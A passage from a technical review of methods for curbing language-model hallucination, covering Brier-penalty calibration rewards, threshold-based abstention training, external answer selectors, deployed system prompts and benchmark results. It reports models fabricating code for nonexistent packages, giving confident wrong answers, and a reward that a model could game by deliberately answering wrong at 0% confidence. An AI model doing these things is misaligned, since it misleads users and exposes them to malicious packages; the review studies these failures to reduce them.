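If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the average reward is

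$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q - q(1-c)^2 - (1-q)c^2 = q^2 - (c-q)^2$$

The last term is zero only when *c* equals *q*, so the average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60%, 0.27 if it states 90% and 0.20 if it states 100%. The *q*² term also rewards choosing the answer that is most likely to be right.

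The credit for right answers is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the credit included, this earns 0, less than the 0.36 for an honest attempt.

Not every proper scoring rule works in this combination. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest 60% answer has an expected reward of 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about −0.07. The deliberately wrong answer still gets 0, which is a higher reward.

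Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the relevant ones. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

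| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier penalty reduced accuracy almost not at all. It also improved AUROC, unlike the calibration reward that Wang and colleagues tested on Qwen3-8B, so the model had learned to do more than lower its confidence overall. On the other question sets, ordinary training worsened the base model's calibration. The Brier penalty roughly halved the base model's calibration error, but the resulting error of 0.21 is still large.

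To test how much of this a prompt could achieve, the researchers also gave the model trained only on right answers the same instructions as the calibrated model, including a request to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The calibrated model had an error of 0.03 with the same instructions, and 0.09 when it was told to skip the analysis.

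*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found a similar pattern in three small Qwen and Gemma models. Rewards based almost entirely on correctness left the models overconfident, while Brier-type rewards generally reduced the overconfidence. The exception was a model that often failed to follow the required answer format.

### Training one model to follow different thresholds

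A model that reports its confidence honestly still needs a rule for when to answer. Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to take that rule from the prompt. Their method, explicit risk thresholding, put a random threshold *t* in each training prompt and set the penalty for an error to *t*/(1 − *t*), as in the theory section. The trained model's hallucination rate hardly changed with the threshold.

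He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to the arithmetic of the training algorithm. The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of replies to each question and strengthens those that earn more than the group's average. It calculates the advantage of reply *i* from the group's mean reward and its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{sd}(R)}$$

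Suppose that four of eight replies are wrong and the other four abstain. At a threshold of 0.5, wrong answers get a reward of −1 and abstentions get 0, so the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. This gives wrong answers an advantage of −1 and abstentions +1. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, so the mean is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, and the advantages are the same.

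Dividing by the standard deviation thus cancels the difference between a small penalty and a large one in any group with only two kinds of outcome. If all eight replies have the same outcome, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Only groups that contain all three outcomes (right answers, wrong answers and abstentions) preserve the difference, and these were rare. Sampling 16 replies instead of 8 did not solve the problem.

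He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, the advantages become ±0.5 at the lower threshold and ±4.5 at the higher one. But this lets high thresholds dominate training, since the penalty is 9 at *t* = 0.9 and 99 at *t* = 0.99. To limit this effect, they multiplied all rewards by (1 − *t*)<sup>*b*</sup>. The factor is positive, so answering still raises the expected reward exactly when *q* is above *t*.

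The model learned to distinguish thresholds when *b* was fixed at 0, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply during training. It hardly distinguished them when *b* was fixed at 1. The final method raised *b* gradually from 0 to 1.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion weights, on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions. They prompted the models to answer only if they were at least as confident as a stated threshold, and otherwise to write "I am not sure." Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The same change barely affected models trained in the ordinary way, with a fixed penalty, or with Wu and colleagues' method.

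On competition mathematics, the trained model responded to threshold differences as small as 0.01, though not perfectly smoothly. As the threshold rose, its wrong answers fell much faster than its right ones.

An accuracy of 81% is still below the requested 90%, and the averages hide large differences between subjects. The table shows results for the larger model. The shortfall is how far accuracy fell below the threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. At threshold *t*, a right answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0.

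| Benchmark | Shortfall, ordinary training | Shortfall, threshold training | Score, ordinary training | Score, threshold training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.221 | 0.000 | −0.169 | 0.091 |
| HotpotQA | 0.038 | 0.009 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| AA-Omniscience (specialist facts) | 0.265 | 0.209 | −0.198 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (obscure facts) | 0.372 | 0.368 | −0.309 | −0.132 |

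On SimpleQA-Verified, the model got only 8% of questions right when it had to answer. Training reduced its losses, but the accuracy of the answers it still gave was almost as far below the threshold as before. The training data, which consisted of mathematics problems and questions with supplied paragraphs, may explain part of this because they gave the model little practice at judging its memory for obscure facts.

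He and colleagues also compared their method with Damani and colleagues' reward, using software to apply the threshold to the model's stated confidence. On the same score, pooled over all questions, stated confidence did better than their method with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214) and worse with the larger one (0.236 against 0.261). Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may not be reliable.

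Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had less success with a smaller experiment in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained Qwen3-14B on 504 trivia questions and ran each version of their method three times. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about 2 percentage points, whether or not the training penalty depended on the threshold. Differences between the versions were inconsistent from run to run.

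Terven and colleagues' reward may explain this result. It was 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one, which is the *b* = 1 version that also failed in He and colleagues' tests. If every reply in a group is an answer, changing *t* shifts all the rewards by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged. The much smaller training set could also explain the result. Division by the standard deviation can't, because Terven and colleagues had turned it off.

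### Scoring answers outside the model

Terven and colleagues got better results by having the model answer every question, scoring each answer separately, and showing only the answers that scored above the threshold. The simplest score was P(True), which they rescaled using 500 trivia questions with known answers. They also trained a selector, a version of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions to predict whether an answer is right.

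The table shows averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, using the same score as before. NQ-Open is a different set of factual questions, and the researchers did not readjust anything for it.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Wrong, of those answered | Score | NQ-Open coverage | Wrong, of those answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
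| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Rescaled P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than P(True) and made fewer errors. Its AUROC was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for P(True). Rescaling P(True) with the selector's training labels brought no improvement, so the gain came from ranking the answers better. The three selector runs took 1.9 hours in total, while the twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours.

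The selector did not transfer well. On NQ-Open, 43% of the answers it showed were wrong, although the thresholds allowed at most 35% and 15%. Every method in the table scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. Automatic grading made the results look somewhat worse than they were, because it rejected 40 correct answers in a reviewed sample of 150 responses, but correcting these errors did not raise the selector's score on NQ-Open above zero. Moon's adjustment of P(True) also failed at some thresholds when the questions changed.

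### Agreement in meaning

Semantic entropy refines the measure of agreement across samples from the first section. It groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and about 0.69 when they split evenly between two dates. The product withholds an answer when the entropy is too high. Calculating the entropy requires no labelled questions, but a developer still needs some to find the cut-off that gives a particular accuracy. Like other measures of agreement, it misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

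Semantic entropy can choose which questions to withhold about as well as a model trained to abstain. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared it with TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the original model would have got wrong an average of 84.6% of the questions withheld by semantic entropy and 84.3% of those withheld by TruthRL. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall because its training had also improved its answers.

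The researchers therefore trained models only to answer correctly and used an external score to decide which answers to show. With a probe as the score, the share of wrong answers averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL at the same coverage, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other methods of abstention training. The advantage over TruthRL was modest, and the probe did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. All the models had seven or eight billion weights, and all the questions were factual.

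A clearer benefit of an external threshold is control over coverage, because a developer can change the threshold without retraining the model. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, its coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set.

Training for accuracy often had the side effect of weakening the models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training.

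### Retrieval, labels and cost

The methods above can withhold a wrong answer but can't replace it with a right one. Retrieval can, because it supplies facts that neither the weights nor the instructions contain. Software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input.

The model must still notice when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. Damani and colleagues tested a similar situation with HotpotQA, giving the model paragraphs that often lacked the necessary facts. After ordinary training, its calibration error was still 0.37, so supplying documents does not by itself make a model's confidence reliable. Zhang and colleagues did not test their method with retrieval.

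| Method | Extra work per question | Labelled questions needed | Problem when the subject changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled P(True) | One short scoring step | 500 in Terven and colleagues' test | The adjustment may no longer fit |
| Trained selector | One scoring step with a fine-tuned model | 2,000 for training and 500 for adjustment | Ranking and adjustment may both get worse |
| Semantic entropy | Several more answers and a comparison of their meanings | None for the score, some to choose a cut-off | The cut-off may no longer fit |
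| Probe | A small calculation on internal activity | Graded answers from the same model, again after retraining | The signal may differ between subjects |
| Retrieval | A search and a longer input | None for the search itself | The documents may not cover the subject |

Developers can sometimes improve calibration without labels. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusted the confidence of post-trained models using base models, which are better calibrated. Using the small Gemma 3 12B as the reference reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 0.212 to 0.070.

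### What the system prompt contributes after training

Even a well-trained model needs to be told which threshold to use, because the right one depends on how much harm an error would do in a particular product. A tool that suggests names for a café can use a much lower threshold than one that checks drug doses. In He and colleagues' experiment, changing the threshold in the prompt changed how often the same model abstained, without retraining.

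He and colleagues used one fixed prompt, so their results don't show whether the model would respond as well to a paraphrase, or to a threshold placed in a long system prompt alongside instructions about tone. Moon's trained model went back to answering nearly everything when the prompt asked for a short reply.

An external check stores its threshold in software, so a developer can change it without editing the prompt. The system prompt can then specify an output format, such as a short answer on its own line, that gives the check a single claim to score.

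## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies that can retrain their models still include instructions about hallucination in their system prompts. Some publish these prompts and outsiders have found others, so the wording is fairly well known. The effect of these instructions is much harder to measure, because a new release usually changes the weights, tools and prompt together. Tests of released models can show which ones make fewer mistakes or abstain more, but not how much any one sentence in a prompt contributed.

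### Apple's "Do not hallucinate"

In August 2024, a Reddit user found what looked like Apple's system prompts in a test version of macOS 15.1. Willison (2024), in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, reproduced one for answering email. It gives the model a draft reply with some questions and answers, and asks for a concise, natural version of no more than 50 words. The prompt ends with the instructions "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information."

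Some experts doubted that a model could reliably follow this instruction, according to heise online's *AI*. The task is easier than answering questions from memory, though, because the email and the draft contain most of the facts the reply needs. Willison later added that Apple might be combining its prompts with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained to work with a particular prompt. If so, the two sentences might work partly because of that training and could be less effective in another developer's product.

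Apple later had problems with a different feature, which summarised news alerts on iPhones. One summary, which appeared to come from the BBC, falsely told some readers that Luigi Mangione, a murder suspect, had shot himself. The BBC complained in December 2024. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the feature also garbled headlines from Sky News, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps on 16 January 2025, according to Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*.

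Apple's instruction "Do not hallucinate" was in the prompt for email replies, and the reports don't establish what instructions Apple gave the model that summarised the news. The suspension of the news summaries is therefore not evidence that the instruction failed.

### Anthropic's changing instructions

Anthropic has left a longer record. It publishes system prompts for its Claude apps, and the first were dated 12 July 2024, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Publishes the 'System Prompts' That Make Claude Tick*. The table shows how the instructions about uncertainty changed. The first three rows come from Anthropic's *System prompts*, and the others from the pages for individual models, Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). (Those two are the Russian and German editions, but the prompts themselves are in English.)

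| Model | What Claude should do when unsure | Limit on warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 3 | Warn that it may hallucinate after giving precise details about a very obscure topic | No warning if the details probably appear online many times |
| Haiku 3.5, text-only chats | Give the same warning, and also warn that citations may be hallucinated | One sentence of caveats per response |
| Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | No warning about hallucination | None |
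| Fable 5, June 2026 | Say when it isn't certain that something it recalls is true, and suggest web search | None |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Do the same, flag facts it can't verify, and say it doesn't know if it has no real basis for an answer | Keep caveats brief |

The early prompts defined an obscure topic as one with information "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet". This resembles the theorem in the theory section about facts seen only once. The model has to judge how common a fact is, which may be easier than judging whether its answer is right. The warning comes at the end of the answer, so it doesn't prevent a false statement, but it tells the user to check.

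In *Claude 3.7 System Prompt*, lennxa noted that Claude 3.7's prompt extended the warning to very recent events and research. The later Claude 4 prompts in the table no longer included the warning. In *comparing system prompts across claude versions*, dbreunig (2025) calls many of the instructions in the 3.7 prompt hot-fixes, short patches for bad behaviour that a developer uses until it has a more robust solution. Claude 4's prompt no longer had these hot-fixes, yet the model correctly handled a trick question about the number of Rs in "strawberry".

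That explanation is plausible for counting letters but less convincing for hallucination, because Anthropic might have dropped the warning for other reasons, such as users finding it annoying. By June 2026, Anthropic was again telling Claude to admit uncertainty about what it recalled.

The September 2026 prompt instructs Claude to say that it "doesn't know rather than guessing" when it has no real basis for a name, figure or other fact, and to say so when it states a fact it can't verify. Without web search, Claude can't verify most of what it recalls, so following the second instruction literally would mean adding a warning to nearly every answer. The prompt also includes instructions to keep caveats brief and focus on the main answer. Claude therefore has to choose which facts need a warning, and the prompt gives it no confidence threshold for that choice.

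Fable 5.1 also had newer training data than Fable 5, with a knowledge cutoff of June instead of January 2026, so even if it hallucinated less, the new sentences in its system prompt might not be the reason. The published text is also incomplete. Anthropic now publishes only one version of each current model's core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) questioned Fable 5.1, which described further blocks of instructions for tools and other features.

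### Testing one sentence

Developers can still test the effect of an individual sentence. Anthropic doesn't add its app prompts to requests sent through its programming interface (API), so a developer could supply the published prompt and ask the same model the same questions with and without the sentence about guessing. This would measure the sentence's effect in that prompt, though not in the full app.

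Amanda Askell of Anthropic recommends a similar approach in advice that lennxa quotes. She suggests that developers collect messages on which the model fails and find a system prompt that fixes them, then look for messages where the new prompt makes the responses worse, revise the prompt, and repeat with a larger set. For an instruction to abstain, these would include questions that the model used to answer correctly and now declines, which a developer who tests only the original failures would miss.

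### Guessing on AA-Omniscience

Tests that give every model the same questions allow a fair comparison of released products. One of them is AA-Omniscience, a set of questions about specialist facts from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm reports accuracy and also a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model guessed at, out of all those it didn't answer correctly:

$$h = \frac{W}{1-R}$$

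Here *R* is the share of all questions the model got right, and *W* is the share it got wrong. A model that always guesses has a rate of 100%, however accurate it is, and one that abstains whenever it would be wrong has a rate of 0%.

Leading models differ greatly. Artificial Analysis gave a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

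This measure is easy to misread without accuracy beside it. The table shows this measure for the SimpleQA results from the section on theory and for two invented models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini on SimpleQA | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% | 57% |
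| Invented model A | 60% | 24% | 16% | 60% | 29% |
| Invented model B | 20% | 24% | 56% | 30% | 55% |

More than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong, so its low hallucination rate doesn't mean users can trust them. The two invented models make the same number of mistakes, but model A's hallucination rate is twice as high because it answers more questions correctly and so abstains on fewer.

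Accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Argon and Astra. Argon was wrong on at most 4% of all the questions, even if it got none right. Astra would have to get at least 93% right to make that few mistakes. However, the rate does not measure how many right answers Argon withheld. Measuring that would take a two-stage test like Zong and colleagues'.

A model's hallucination rate may change when a developer adds a prompt, as GPT-5 mini's did when it was told never to abstain. A developer who chooses a model for its low hallucination rate should therefore test it again with the product's own system prompt.

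### Hedging without a request for it

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate counts wrong answers but does not measure how certain they sound. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined how certain wrong answers sound in five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. The system prompt asked only for accurate and concise answers, so any hedging was unprompted.

The researchers asked 142 factual questions in two forms, complete and incomplete. For example, the complete form of one question asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, while the incomplete form asked which tribe "this chief" belonged to. A good response to the incomplete form would usually ask who the user means.

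| Outcome | Complete question | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong share of answers given | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers that contained a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |

When information was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time, which kept the total number of wrong answers from rising. Only 5.7% of the answers they did give mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption about it.

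Across both forms, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Under the same system prompt, this share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The models hedged more often on wrong answers (24.7%) than on right ones (11.1%), but hedging distinguished the two barely better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

The request for concise answers may have discouraged hedging, and the study tested no other system prompt for comparison. The error rates are also somewhat too high because fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models couldn't see. Excluding those questions, 34.1% of answers to complete questions and 48.8% of answers to incomplete ones were wrong.

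Some developers deliberately limit requests for clarification. In the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic told the model to make a reasonable attempt when minor details are missing, and to ask first only if the request is unanswerable without them. The question about "this chief" clearly can't be answered without knowing which chief is meant. A model has to recognise such gaps to follow the rule, and the five open models often answered these questions as if nothing were missing.

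### Code for things that do not exist

A model can also fabricate when it writes software. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 programming requests that no one could fulfil. Some asked for mathematically impossible algorithms, and others named software packages that don't exist. The study also included 91 similar but possible requests to check whether the models refused too often.

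The models fabricated code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. Most of the remaining responses were sensible in other ways, such as correcting a misspelled name. The fabrication rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. Only one of the 1,547 responses to possible requests was a refusal.

In one request, a user on a deadline wanted to use a JavaScript package called dotenv-vault-lite. No such package exists, but DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. This mistake is dangerous because an attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it.

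Dasu and colleagues found that differences between user messages explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained only 15%. They did not vary the system prompt, so the 34% does not measure how much a developer's instructions can achieve. Both figures also depend on the mix of messages and models in the study, and the 15% would have been smaller if the models had been more similar.

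How often models fabricated code depended heavily on the kind of flaw in the request. They did so for only 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, but for 94% of those with a plausible, invented JavaScript package. For impossible algorithms and contradictory requirements, the fabrication rate was 84% among the smallest models and 32% among larger ones. The gap was smaller for plausible things that don't exist, at 88% and 61%. A model can work out that two requirements conflict, but it can't deduce from a package's name whether anyone has published it.

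The fabrication rate also varied with the wording of the request. It was 64% when the user asked for an example for internal documentation and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the programming language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so differences between the requests could account for part of the gap. The ranking of the wordings by fabrication rate stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the type of request.

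About two thirds of the fabrications came with no warning. In another 19%, the model stated that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues suggest that software could hold back code when the model's reply contains such a doubt. They also recommend checking package names against official registries, which would catch many invented packages whether or not the model expressed doubt. However, a registry check would miss the 43% of fabrications that used only real packages and could run normally, because the false claim was in a comment, a function name or the explanation.
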